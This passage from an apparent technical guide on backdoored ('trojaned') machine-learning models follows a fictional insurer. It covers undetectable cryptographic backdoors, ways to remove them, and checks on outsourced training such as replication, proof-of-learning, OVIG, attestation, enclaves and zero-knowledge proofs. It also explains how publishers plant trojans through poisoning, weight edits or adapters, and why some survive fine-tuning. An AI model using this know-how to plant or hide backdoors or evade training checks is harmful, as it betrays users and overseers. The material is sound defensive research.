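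A dishonest provider draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal but depends on a secret list $s$. For every $i$, the value of $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input therefore shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\big)\;\approx\;-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

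Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classification flips unless the original sum was too close to zero. Detecting the trojan means distinguishing the altered numbers from random ones, which is as hard as solving the lattice problems. Unlike the signature version, this trojan lets anyone who sees an input both before and after the change subtract one from the other to find $s$, and then use it on any other input.

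Because of this attack, a client who checks whether the provider ran the right algorithm on the right data must also check where the random numbers came from.

### Why most practical trojans are not covered

These theorems show that, if their assumptions hold, some trojans escape every efficient detector. A clean result from such a detector therefore can't prove that a model is safe. But a trojan planted by ordinary means may still be easy to find.

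The signature construction fits Harrow's situation poorly. It adds a checker beside the original network, much like the design that Gu and colleagues ruled out because the client would notice the changed architecture. Harrow also receives the weights, so the construction's guarantee, which covers only testers limited to sending queries, doesn't apply. The guarantee is more relevant to API customers, who see neither the weights nor the architecture.

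The stronger guarantee applies to networks whose hidden layer stays random. Developers normally start a deep network with random weights and then train all its layers, which could destroy the hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a "proof of concept" and leave open whether such a trojan could survive further training. They expect trojans planted by poisoning data generally not to meet their definition, since spectral filters can detect them.

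A training provider can provably make any network resist fine-tuning by combining three copies of it and taking a majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any one weight can't change the vote, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged. However, the new network is about three times as large as the original, and a client who fine-tuned it would probably find it suspicious that none of the weights had changed.

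Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that control over training matters for this kind of secrecy. If an attacker teaches a network to recognise a trigger using only the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the trigger's rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

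Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the sequence, the attacked models applied it to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sets of models did no better than guessing. The attacked models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

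A provider can escape this limit by tampering with the random numbers or writing the weights directly, as in the known cryptographic trojans. The result also assumes that the defender has many labelled examples of triggered inputs, which Harrow wouldn't have. It is about working out the trigger's rule rather than detecting that a trojan exists.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

A client that can't rule out a trojan can still try to disable it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the trojan. A provider who knows how much noise the client will add can design a trojan that needs a larger change.

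Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed an approach that doesn't depend on the size of the trigger. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The idea comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo some fixed number, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

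$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The $u$ cancels out, so the result is $x+y$ if all three calls are correct. The chance that any of the calls is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer gives the right result almost every time, even if the program's direct answer for $x+y$ is wrong.

The same approach can work on a model. Suppose Harrow outsources a model that predicts repair costs from 100 measurements, and the true cost is close to a linear function of them. Someone submits a claim that may contain a trigger. Harrow picks two random points on a straight line through the claim and runs the model on those points instead of on the claim itself. It then uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the cost of the claim. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

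Harrow chooses the points so that each one looks like a random claim on its own. The model must be accurate on most random claims, which Harrow can check beforehand, so the attacker can corrupt only a few of the answers. The answer the model would have given for the claim itself does not matter.

However, extending the line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the guarantee requires the errors on most inputs to be smaller than the final error by a factor of 20 times the number of measurements, or 2,000 here. To estimate a cost to within 100 euros, Harrow would need a model accurate to within 5 cents on most claims, and the true costs would have to follow a linear formula just as closely. The proof also assumes that the measurements are spread evenly over their possible range.

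Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give similar methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. With yes-or-no inputs, the client queries the suspect model to learn which combinations of inputs matter, then measures their importance again using its own trusted data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same combinations, so the provider's choices have almost no effect on the final model.

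All these methods depend on knowing something about the correct answers. The researchers prove that if the answers have no structure to exploit, removing a trojan takes about as much data as training a new model. They offer no method for photographs or text, so Harrow couldn't use them on its letters. The methods work best on simple tasks, for which a client is most likely to be able to train its own model.

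### Which providers are most likely to attack

None of these papers estimates how often training providers are malicious, so a client has to judge the risk from how easily each party could interfere and what that party would lose if caught.

A large cloud company has the technical means to plant a Trojan, but it would risk its whole business to control one insurer's classifier, and it would have to hide the interference from its own staff and auditors. A dishonest employee or government pressure is a more plausible cause than company policy. For most clients, an attack by the provider is probably the least likely of the four cases, although a defence ministry might reasonably consider it more likely.

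A compromised account is a more likely problem than a dishonest provider. Someone who steals the login of one of Harrow's engineers may be able to do much of what the provider could, without its help, including replacing the dataset, editing the training script or swapping the finished weights. The provider's logs would then be useful evidence, because the thief might not be able to alter them.

A small training vendor has less reputation to lose and fewer people who might notice an attack. It may also rent its machines from another company, which adds a supplier to the inventory. Clients often hire such vendors for their expertise and let them choose the architecture and training schedule. The client then has no specification of its own to check the result against, and the vendor has almost as much power as the publisher of a pre-trained model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider this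 case much harder to defend than one where the provider supplies only computing power.

A volunteer network, in which strangers contribute their computers to train a shared model, is the easiest to enter because an attacker may only need to sign up. As in collaborative learning, a single participant has limited control but may still plant a trojan that lasts for a while. An attacker who registers many machines has more influence.

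A company like Harrow, which uses a large provider, is likely to reduce the risk more by protecting its own accounts than by moving to another large provider.

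## Checking training that someone else has run

The service that trained Harrow's claims classifier could have changed the data, the loss or the weights, and the file it returned contains no record of any such changes. Harrow can inspect the file, but most inspection methods rely on assumptions about what a trojan looks like. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker who runs the training can often evade these methods. They proposed checking the training instead, by giving the same job to several providers. The client can then notice if one returns a model that behaves differently, without knowing anything about the trojan.

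### Giving the same job to several providers

Their method, Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD), works as follows when the client uses 16 providers and assumes that at least eight are honest:

1. The client picks one provider as the primary server and splits the training into short sub-runs, for example of 2,000 steps each. It fixes the starting weights, the data and the training schedule.
2. The primary server trains for one sub-run and returns the weights. The client sends them back with the next job, and so on until training ends.
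3. For a random selection of sub-runs, the client also sends the same job to the other 15 providers. The primary server doesn't know which sub-runs these are.
4. The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Sixteen models make 120 pairs.
5. Eight honest providers account for 28 of those pairs. The client sorts the distances and looks for the 28 neighbouring values that vary least.
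6. If the primary server is honest, seven of its 15 distances should fit into that cluster. A statistical test compares them, and the client flags the server if such a poor fit would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The method works because models that honest providers train from the same starting weights differ only by chance, so the distances between them are small and similar. Dishonest providers must also train a trojan into the network. If each plants a different trojan, their models are far from the honest providers' models and from each other.

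The distance between two models has to reflect how they behave, because networks with almost the same weights can behave differently. Jia and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit this if the client compared only weights. They prefer Zest, which hides parts of some reference inputs and records how each model's answers change. Two models are close if they rely on the same parts of the input.

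In the main tests, eight servers were honest and eight each planted a different trojan. Most experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, and checked a sub-run of five passes from the middle. Over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, RTTD judged the servers correctly in 239 of 240 cases, or 99.6%. It caught the dishonest servers in all 120 cases, and its one mistake was a false alarm about an honest server. The paper's abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but that figure also counts the honest servers.

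RTTD was also correct about all five servers when they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to sort news articles by topic. But Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable distance measure for models that generate text. Harrow could therefore use RTTD for its claims classifier but not for the assistant that drafts replies.

### How much to replicate

A check can reveal tampering only in the sub-run it covers. Suppose the client replicates each sub-run with a probability of 10%, and a check on a tampered sub-run catches it 95% of the time. Each tampered sub-run then has a 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% chance of exposing the provider. If the provider tampers with $j$ sub-runs, the chance of catching it at least once is

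$$1-(1-0.095)^j$$

The client's chance of catching the provider is about 95% if the provider tampers with 30 sub-runs, 39% if it tampers with five and 9.5% if it tampers with one. To have a 95% chance of catching a provider that tampers with only five, the client would have to replicate about 47% of the training.

The low end of this range matters most, because a sub-run can be long. Training in the CIFAR-10 experiments had only about 45 sub-runs, and tampering with one could be enough to give a trojan some effect. Jia and colleagues point out that later honest training may make the network forget a trojan planted early, and that the primary server isn't told how many sub-runs remain, so it can't wait for the last one. A client could therefore always replicate the final few. Shorter sub-runs also help, because honestly trained models have less time to diverge, but the client must then send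 and receive the weights more often.

Each additional provider that repeats a sub-run adds the full cost of that sub-run. With eight providers, replicating 10% of the training adds 70% (0.10 × 7) to the computing bill, and replicating 47% adds about 330%. The client also pays for the distance measurements, which usually cost much less.

The statistical test needs about six honest providers regardless of the total, so with 15 providers, 40% honest is enough. Few companies have accounts with that many clouds, so Jia and colleagues also tried smaller numbers. With five servers, they replaced the test with a simpler search for outliers, which made no mistakes, though they had chosen its threshold to suit those results. With three servers, one of them dishonest, they sent each job to every server five times and treated the 15 returned models as coming from 15 servers. This exposed the dishonest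 server, but it requires 14 extra runs of each replicated sub-run, so replicating 10% of the training adds 140% to the bill.

Repeating jobs like this works only if most of the servers are honest. A dishonest server can return the same trojaned model five times, and those copies will cluster tightly. The same happens when providers collude. Competing cloud companies seem unlikely to collude, but three small training vendors may all rent machines from the same company, which could tamper with all three jobs in the same way.

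Honest providers can also fail a check. If each check wrongly flags an honest server 1% of the time, a client that runs 20 checks has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should repeat a failed check before accusing anyone. Jia and colleagues note that a stricter threshold of 0.1% would have removed their one error without missing any dishonest server.

If someone poisons the dataset or alters the script before the client sends out the job, every provider will train the same trojan into the model and all the checks will pass. RTTD therefore does not protect against an attacker who steals an engineer's login and changes the job.

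### Why a replay never matches exactly

Two machines usually produce slightly different weights from the same instructions, even when nobody has tampered with the training. The simpler check of repeating part of the training on one trusted machine and comparing hashes of the resulting weights would therefore usually reject training that was done correctly.

Computers store most of a network's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the chip, the software and sometimes the timing. Each training step starts from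 the weights the previous step produced, so the differences can build up.

Hashes of the weights would differ even between honest machines, so the verifier has to measure how far the provider's weights are from its own and accept any difference below a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the verifier will reject honest providers, and if it is too high, a dishonest provider can hide its tampering within the permitted error. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that nobody can choose the best threshold at present, because there is no precise model of how the noise behind these differences affects training.

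Engineers can force different machines to round the same way, or record every rounding decision so that a verifier can repeat it. Both approaches slow training or produce large logs.

### Proof-of-learning

The earliest of these replay schemes, proof-of-learning, dates from 2021. Its main purpose was to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it, for example in a dispute with someone who had stolen the weights. A client can also use it to check outsourced training.

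The provider saves the weights every $k$ steps, along with a list of the examples used at each step, signatures of the data, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier loads the saved weights $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps and obtains its own version, $W'_{t+k}$. It accepts the interval if

$$d(W_{t+k},\,W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the threshold. The verifier sets $\delta$ above the error it expects from hardware noise and far below the distance between two separate training runs that started from different random numbers. To save time, it repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most, on the theory that forged records contain unusually large jumps.

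The computation and storage needed for verification depend on how many intervals the verifier repeats and how often the provider saves the weights. Saving them after every step would take an enormous amount of storage, but longer intervals let more noise accumulate and so require a looser threshold.

Proof-of-learning has not been proven secure. Its inventors tried several ways of forging a training record, and all of them took at least as much computation as honest training. Fang and colleagues later showed that an attacker could produce false records that pass the check with much less computation than training requires. They concluded that no one can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed both robustness and the overhead for large models as unsolved.

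Forging a claim of ownership is a different problem from planting a trojan, and Harrow is concerned only with trojans. But a cheater can exploit a loose threshold in a proof-of-learning check to do either, so passing the check is weak evidence that a provider planted no trojan.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make the threshold harder to exploit. The system is for clients who pay a provider to adapt an existing model. It is "optimistic", meaning it accepts the provider's work by default and checks only a random part of it.

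Before training starts, the client publishes the starting model, the dataset, the random seeds and the complete schedule. During training, the provider saves the weights, plus any other state needed to resume, at the end of every interval of, say, 2,000 steps. It then posts a hash of all these records on a blockchain, a public ledger whose entries nobody can alter. A random number drawn after the hash is posted determines which intervals a committee of verifiers will replay. By then the provider can no longer change its records, and it couldn't have known which intervals to train without tampering.

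For each chosen interval, a committee member starts from the provider's saved weights and repeats the training. It then runs the same batch of examples through its own final weights and the provider's, and compares the resulting gradients number by number. Su and colleagues chose gradients because later steps in an update, such as clipping, can shrink the traces of tampering in the weights. They compare the whole spread of differences, from the smallest to the largest, because a single distance could hide a large change to a few numbers.

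The permitted differences come from a short honest run that the client or a helper repeats on several types of graphics processor. Su and colleagues used ten and, when testing attacks, set the limits at three times the largest differences they had seen. Even without this margin, the check rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps. When they applied limits from one dataset to another, it rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals.

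OVIG detected every case of skipped data, outdated updates, reduced numerical precision and altered inputs in the intervals it checked. It also blocked an adaptive attacker who knew the limits and tried to change the model's answers on chosen inputs. RTTD and proof-of-learning each let this attacker succeed in at least one setting, and proof-of-learning became easier to evade as the intervals grew longer. Su and colleagues set up these rival methods themselves. The attack did not use a trigger, so the results are indirect evidence about trojans.

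OVIG increased computation by 14.3% when a five-member committee checked 5% of the training, not counting the initial calibration. Saving records every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. These figures are for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, of which the provider trained only 24.9 million. Su and colleagues estimate that a scheme that recorded rounding decisions would have needed more than 1,100 times as much storage.

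As with RTTD, the success rate applies only to what the committee checks. A provider that tampers with five of 500 intervals has about a 23% chance of being caught if the committee opens 25. OVIG makes up for this with a deposit, which the provider loses if it fails a check. By Su and colleagues' formula, if the chance of detection is $p$, the chance of wrongly failing an honest provider is $\eta$, and successful cheating is worth $V$ to the provider, then $V$ adds

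$$\frac{(1-p)\,V}{p-\eta}$$

to the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable. With $p$ = 5% and $\eta$ = 0.5%, this is about 21 times $V$. A trojan that let an attacker collect €100,000 in false insurance claims would therefore require an extra deposit of about €2.1 million. Deposits are better suited to discouraging providers from skipping work, which saves them relatively little.

The client must also trust that most of the committee is honest and that whoever set the limits did so honestly. Harrow would have to show the committee its customers' letters, because the committee needs to see the training data and OVIG offers no way to keep it private.

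As a useful side effect, OVIG fixes the random numbers before training. If the client or a public source supplies the seeds, a dishonest provider can't choose them to hide a trojan, as it could in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Recording a fingerprint of every step

Whereas OVIG has other people's machines repeat the work, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the trainer's own machine repeat it and give the verifier a certificate to check. They designed the system mainly for researchers to prove what data they had trained on, but an outside provider could use it too.

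A small program called an attestor runs alongside training and, at every step, records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state (the running averages that many training methods keep) and the data. Each record includes a hash of the previous one and a signature made with a key used only once, so nobody can later remove or rewrite a record without breaking the chain. The fingerprints at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, which makes it hard to swap the weights in between.

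After recording a step, the attestor decides at random whether to replay it. It replays 1% of steps, using the same machine and compiled program to avoid most of the variation between machines. The client, which needs no graphics processor, checks the signatures, the links between records and the replay results, and confirms that the model it received matches the last fingerprint.

Hashing each full weight matrix at every step would take too long, so the attestor multiplies the matrix by a much smaller set of fixed random directions and hashes the result as a fingerprint. Liu and Sharma prove that a change that leaves this fingerprint intact can't be confined to a few weights. They also tried to alter a model without changing its fingerprint, but could not do so without damaging its ordinary behaviour.

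On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, trained on two graphics processors, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This was a favourable case, because processors that share a model spend time waiting for each other and the attestor can run during those waits. When tests altered as much of the training data as earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning, the system detected the tampering almost every time.

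It is again weak against tampering in only a few steps. Replaying 1% of steps would give a 92% chance of catching a provider that altered 250 steps, but only about a 25% chance of catching one that altered 30.

The client must also trust a program that runs on the provider's own computer. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code so that the provider can't easily read its keys or imitate it. They call it an engineering assumption that nobody will manage to do so, but a determined provider has every opportunity to try. They also describe a slower version that replaces the scrambled program with a cryptographic proof.

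A valid certificate shows that the declared program ran throughout training. The system can keep that program secret from the verifier, but a client worried about trojans should insist on seeing it, because a program that plants a trojan at every step would also get a valid certificate.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The client compares this hash with that of its own training script. The client doesn't have to repeat any of the training, so rounding differences don't affect the check.

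Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe enclaves as fast but point out that the client must trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design. Su and colleagues add that researchers have recently found weaknesses in enclaves that run heavily optimised AI workloads, both in the chips and in the surrounding machine. Someone who owns the machine and can open its case is in the best position to exploit these weaknesses.

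The signed hash does not protect against code poisoning, since the enclave will run and sign for a library with an altered loss function. Harrow's script must also check the hash of the dataset, or the provider could give it different letters.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince a client that it did a computation correctly, without revealing the private data it used. The provider first commits to the dataset and the starting weights by publishing a short fingerprint of each, so that it can't swap in different ones later. It then expresses a training step as a long list of equations and produces a proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. The client can check the proof in seconds or less.

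A cryptographic proof of training gives the strongest guarantee of these methods. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a provider that swaps an example, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting such as the learning rate has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. The client doesn't need to trust any company or committee, but it does have to trust the cryptography and check that the equations describe the training it ordered.

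The difficulty is that the proof is slow to produce. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for fine-tuning with small adapters, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the higher figure, a short job of 1,500 steps would take more than four days to prove but only about six minutes to train.

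Proofs are slow partly because they use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for quick, approximate arithmetic on small ones. Exact arithmetic removes rounding noise, but the provider must first convert the model to whole numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 TB of memory in total, which fits on a single graphics processor only because the system handles one layer at a time.

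Zero-knowledge proofs of training are recent but have advanced quickly. *zkDL* (2023) claimed to be the first for deep learning training, and Liu and Sharma report that it proves each update in just under a second for a model with 10 million parameters. But the largest systems still prove only adapter fine-tuning, in which most of the weights stay fixed. Proving a full pretraining run, in which every weight changes over hundreds of thousands of steps, remains impractical.

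A provider can reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of training steps, as two systems described in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) do. If proving a step costs 1,000 times as much as running it, proving 1% of the steps would still add ten times the original cost of training, and a provider that tampered with only a few steps would probably go undetected.

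Another shortcut is to prove something about the finished model. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the provider commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses some test inputs, and the provider proves how well the model performs on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. The proof stops a provider from inventing its test scores but, like any accuracy test, does little against trojans.

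### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods. Trusted hardware has no entry for model size because it is a family of products rather than a single system that researchers have tested.

| Method | What the provider records | What the verifier recomputes | Added cost | Largest model tested | What the client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated training (RTTD) | Weights after each sub-run | A random share of sub-runs, through other providers | The share replicated times the number of extra providers | VGG-19 (images) and BERT (text), as classifiers | Enough honest providers that don't collude |
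| Proof-of-learning | Weights at intervals, order of the data, settings | Selected intervals | Storage, plus the replayed intervals | Qwen3-4B, in Su and colleagues' comparison | That nobody exploits the threshold, which is known to be possible |
| OVIG | Trained weights and optimizer state at intervals | Random intervals, through a committee | 14.3% with 5% checked | Qwen3-4B, partly trained | An honest majority on the committee and honest calibration |
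| Training Witnesses | Fingerprints of every step | Signatures and links; the provider's machine replays 1% of steps | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters | The attestor program |
| Trusted hardware | A signed hash of the program | Nothing; it checks the signature | Low | – | The chip's maker and the enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments and a proof | Nothing; it checks the proof | About 1,000 times the training | 13 billion parameters, adapters only | The cryptography and the equations |

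Harrow could reasonably use replicated training for its claims classifier. The model is small, so even doubling or tripling the training bill might cost less than a day of an engineer's time, and the company could send the jobs to several large clouds that have little reason to collude. It would have to show its letters to all of them, though.

The assistant is harder to check. OVIG and Training Witnesses are the closest fit, but both are new, and only their inventors have reported testing them. If Harrow's engineers run their own script on rented machines, trusted hardware is probably the most practical choice, since it needs no second provider and adds little to the cost. They could also save the weights at regular intervals and repeat a few random stretches of training on another company's machines. Differences larger than hardware noise would be a reason to investigate, although a close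 match would not rule out careful tampering.

A managed service that returns only the finished weights makes most of these checks impossible. Harrow would need to agree on access to intermediate weights, random seeds and logs before signing the contract, because the service may delete them as soon as the job ends.

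## Pre-trained models: what a model's publisher can do

The language model behind Harrow's assistant had finished training before Harrow chose it, so it is too late to check the training run. The publisher controls the data, training schedule, network structure and weights until the user runs or adapts the model.

Unlike a training provider, a publisher doesn't have to match a client's network structure or meet a client's accuracy target, and it also writes the description that users read. But it doesn't know who will download the model, what they will train it to do, or whether the model will ever receive an input containing the trigger. A trojan in Harrow's base model, for example, is useful to the attacker only if it survives training on 50,000 claim letters.

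The publisher may not be the developer whose name is on the model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies warn that someone may have modified or repackaged such a model before a business obtains it. They advise checking its cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, and recording a missing signature as an open risk. The signature check exposes a copy that someone else altered, but not a trojan that the original developer planted.

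### Full weights, an adapter or an API

How much control the publisher keeps depends on what the user takes from it.

| What the user takes | What the publisher determines | When the publisher loses control | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | The structure and every weight | At download | Inspect, edit or fine-tune the model; filter its inputs |
| An adapter for a base model the user trusts | The adapter's weights | At download | All of the above; detach the adapter |
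| An API | Everything up to the answer it returns | Never | Filter or alter inputs; check the answers |

An adapter adds a correction to some of the base model's weight matrices. In the most common design, the corrected matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ is a matrix from the base model, and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner matrices that make up the adapter. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a $B$ that is 16 columns wide and an $A$ that is 16 rows high, the adapter needs only 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

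A correction of this size may be enough for a trojan. The programme of a 2026 security conference run by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, includes a talk on a poisoned adapter built on one consumer graphics card. According to the abstract, the adapter preserves the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. In one variant, the model writes clean code while the trojan leaks secrets through the agent's tool use. The speaker also plans to cover what didn't work, including adapters that ruined the model's ordinary performance when merged into it. An abstract is weak evidence, but the attack it describes is close to what Boisvert and colleagues measured in agents.

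If Harrow trusts its base model, it can give the same letters to the model with and without the German adapter and compare the replies. It should do this before fine-tuning, because once its engineers have merged the adapter into the base weights and trained the result, they can no longer recover the base model by detaching the adapter. They should at least keep the original files.

An API operator can replace the model overnight, or for one customer only. The operator could also attack without a trojan in the weights. An ordinary program in front of the model could look for the trigger and return the attacker's answer, and the customer couldn't tell the difference. However, Help Net Security notes that online services often come with guardrails and security monitoring, which a company running open weights has to supply itself.

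### How a trojan gets into a finished model

The publisher can implant a trojan by training the model on poisoned samples, as Gu and colleagues did in *BadNets*. It can do this while building the model or by retraining a copy of a clean one. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared eight attacks on image classifiers and found that training from scratch often produced better trojans than altering a clean model. This result favours an attacker with the resources of a large developer, although altering someone else's model is much cheaper.

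An attacker can also edit the weights directly. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe did this in BadEngram, an attack on the built-in memory from which some recent language models retrieve learned information. Help Net Security reports that the edits changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters in a controlled experiment. Someone who only used the model might never notice such a small change, but anyone who compared the file's hash with the original would detect it immediately.

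The third option is to add a module to the network. One of the attacks in *TrojanZoo* adds a part that recognises the trigger and overwrites the prediction, while the original network handles all other inputs. Gu and colleagues ruled out this approach for a training provider, since the client would notice the changed structure. A publisher chooses the structure, so it can present the module as part of the design. Pang and colleagues point out that checking the model's specification makes such a change easier to catch. This check works for a file that is supposed to contain a standard network such as ResNet-50, but a new design has no independent specification to check against.

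The attacker may also want the user's data. A publisher can prepare a base model so that fine-tuning makes it memorise private text, which someone with access to the finished model can later extract. Harrow couldn't protect its claim letters from this by training on its own computers.

### Malicious code in a model file

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Some file formats and loading tools run code that comes with the model, so loading the file can give an attacker access to the computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from trojans and recommends traditional software security and malware scanning as the first defence. Users can also avoid formats that run code.

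Malware scanners look for malicious code, so they don't find trojans. A trojan is harmful behaviour the network has learned, stored in weights that are numbers like any other model's.

Published counts of "malicious models" often refer to models that contain malware. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the software security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models (less than 0.04%) on Hugging Face, a large public repository. This figure does not measure how many models contain trojans.

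### Why fine-tuning can leave a trojan in place

If none of the user's examples contains the trigger, changing the weights that matter only when the trigger is present does little to reduce the loss, so fine-tuning leaves them mostly unchanged.

This is easiest to see in a language model, which stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. If the trigger is a string that appears nowhere in Harrow's letters, its embedding has no effect on the model's output for any letter. The gradient for those numbers is therefore zero at every step, though some training methods also shrink all weights slightly. Similarly, a ReLU neuron deeper in the network that outputs zero for every clean input receives a gradient of zero from all of them.

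But a trojan also relies on weights that the model needs for its ordinary work, and fine-tuning does change those. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, describe the effect of one training step like this:

$$L_P(\theta-\eta\nabla L_F(\theta)) - L_P(\theta) \;\approx\; -\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L_F$ is the loss on the user's data. $L_P$ is the loss on triggered inputs, measured against the answers the attacker wants, so it is low while the trojan works. The left-hand side is how much the step changes $L_P$.

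The product on the right is the sum, over all weights, of the two gradients multiplied together. Only weights that both tasks use can contribute, because a weight that only the trigger uses has zero gradient on the user's data. Fine-tuning on clean data raises $L_P$ and weakens the trojan if the sum is negative, but strengthens the trojan if it is positive.

Even slight interference can build up. Suppose the trojaned model gives the attacker's answer a probability of 99%, which is a loss of about 0.01, and the user fine-tunes for 3,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00002. If the product stays at −50, each step raises $L_P$ by 0.001, so the loss ends at about 3.01 and the probability falls to 5%. If the product stays at −0.5, the probability is still about 96%. In real training the product would vary, and the formula ignores smaller effects, so these numbers only illustrate how fine-tuning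 can weaken one trojan much more than another with the same initial success rate.

The result also depends on which weights the user trains. Pang and colleagues distinguish full tuning, which updates the whole network, from partial tuning, which updates only the final classifier. Partial tuning leaves the part of the network that recognises the trigger unchanged, as was largely the case in Gu and colleagues' experiment with Swedish traffic signs. Training an adapter also leaves the base weights unchanged, although the adapter may still alter how the model responds to the trigger. If Harrow fine-tunes this way to save money, it is less likely to overwrite a trojan.

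Examples that contain the trigger together with a correct answer work much better. According to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a press report on the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 100 examples that showed a model how to ignore the trigger greatly weakened a trojan planted with 250 malicious examples. With 2,000, the trojan almost disappeared. Harrow couldn't write such examples without knowing the trigger, unless its own letters happened to contain it.

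An attacker therefore has a reason to choose a trigger that is unlikely to appear in users' data. Kurita and colleagues expected fine-tuning to overwrite a trojan triggered by a common word. A common word would also set off the trojan by accident and reveal it. But the trigger doesn't have to be unusual. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with agents, a trojan triggered by a company name in a file path survived later training far better than one triggered by a rare string.

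### Early attacks designed around fine-tuning

Kurita and colleagues tested their explanation on BERT, a language model from 2018. They acted first as a publisher who releases a poisoned copy, then as a user who fine-tunes all its weights to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were rare two-letter strings, and inserting one into a negative review was meant to make the model classify the review as positive. The attacker didn't know the user's learning rate or training method. In one test the attacker had the user's dataset, and in the others only reviews from another source.

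They compared a simple trojan with one designed to withstand fine-tuning, and took their measurements after the user's training. For comparison, a clean model scored 92.9% on ordinary reviews, and the triggers changed its answer 4.2% of the time.

| Data the attacker had | Simple trojan: attack success | Simple trojan: benign accuracy | Prepared trojan: attack success | Prepared trojan: benign accuracy |
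|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own dataset | 100% | 91.5% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Film reviews from IMDb | 14.5% | 83.1% | 99.8% | 92.7% |
| Reviews from Yelp | 100% | 90.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Product reviews from Amazon | 100% | 91.4% | 100% | 92.2% |

The simple trojan usually survived three passes of ordinary fine-tuning without any special preparation. It failed only with the IMDb reviews, where it also lowered the model's accuracy by almost ten percentage points, enough for many users to reject it. The prepared version worked almost every time and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, so an accuracy test would be very unlikely to reveal it.

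The peer-reviewed study appeared at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. However, it dealt with a small classifier, and the attacker knew the user's intended task.

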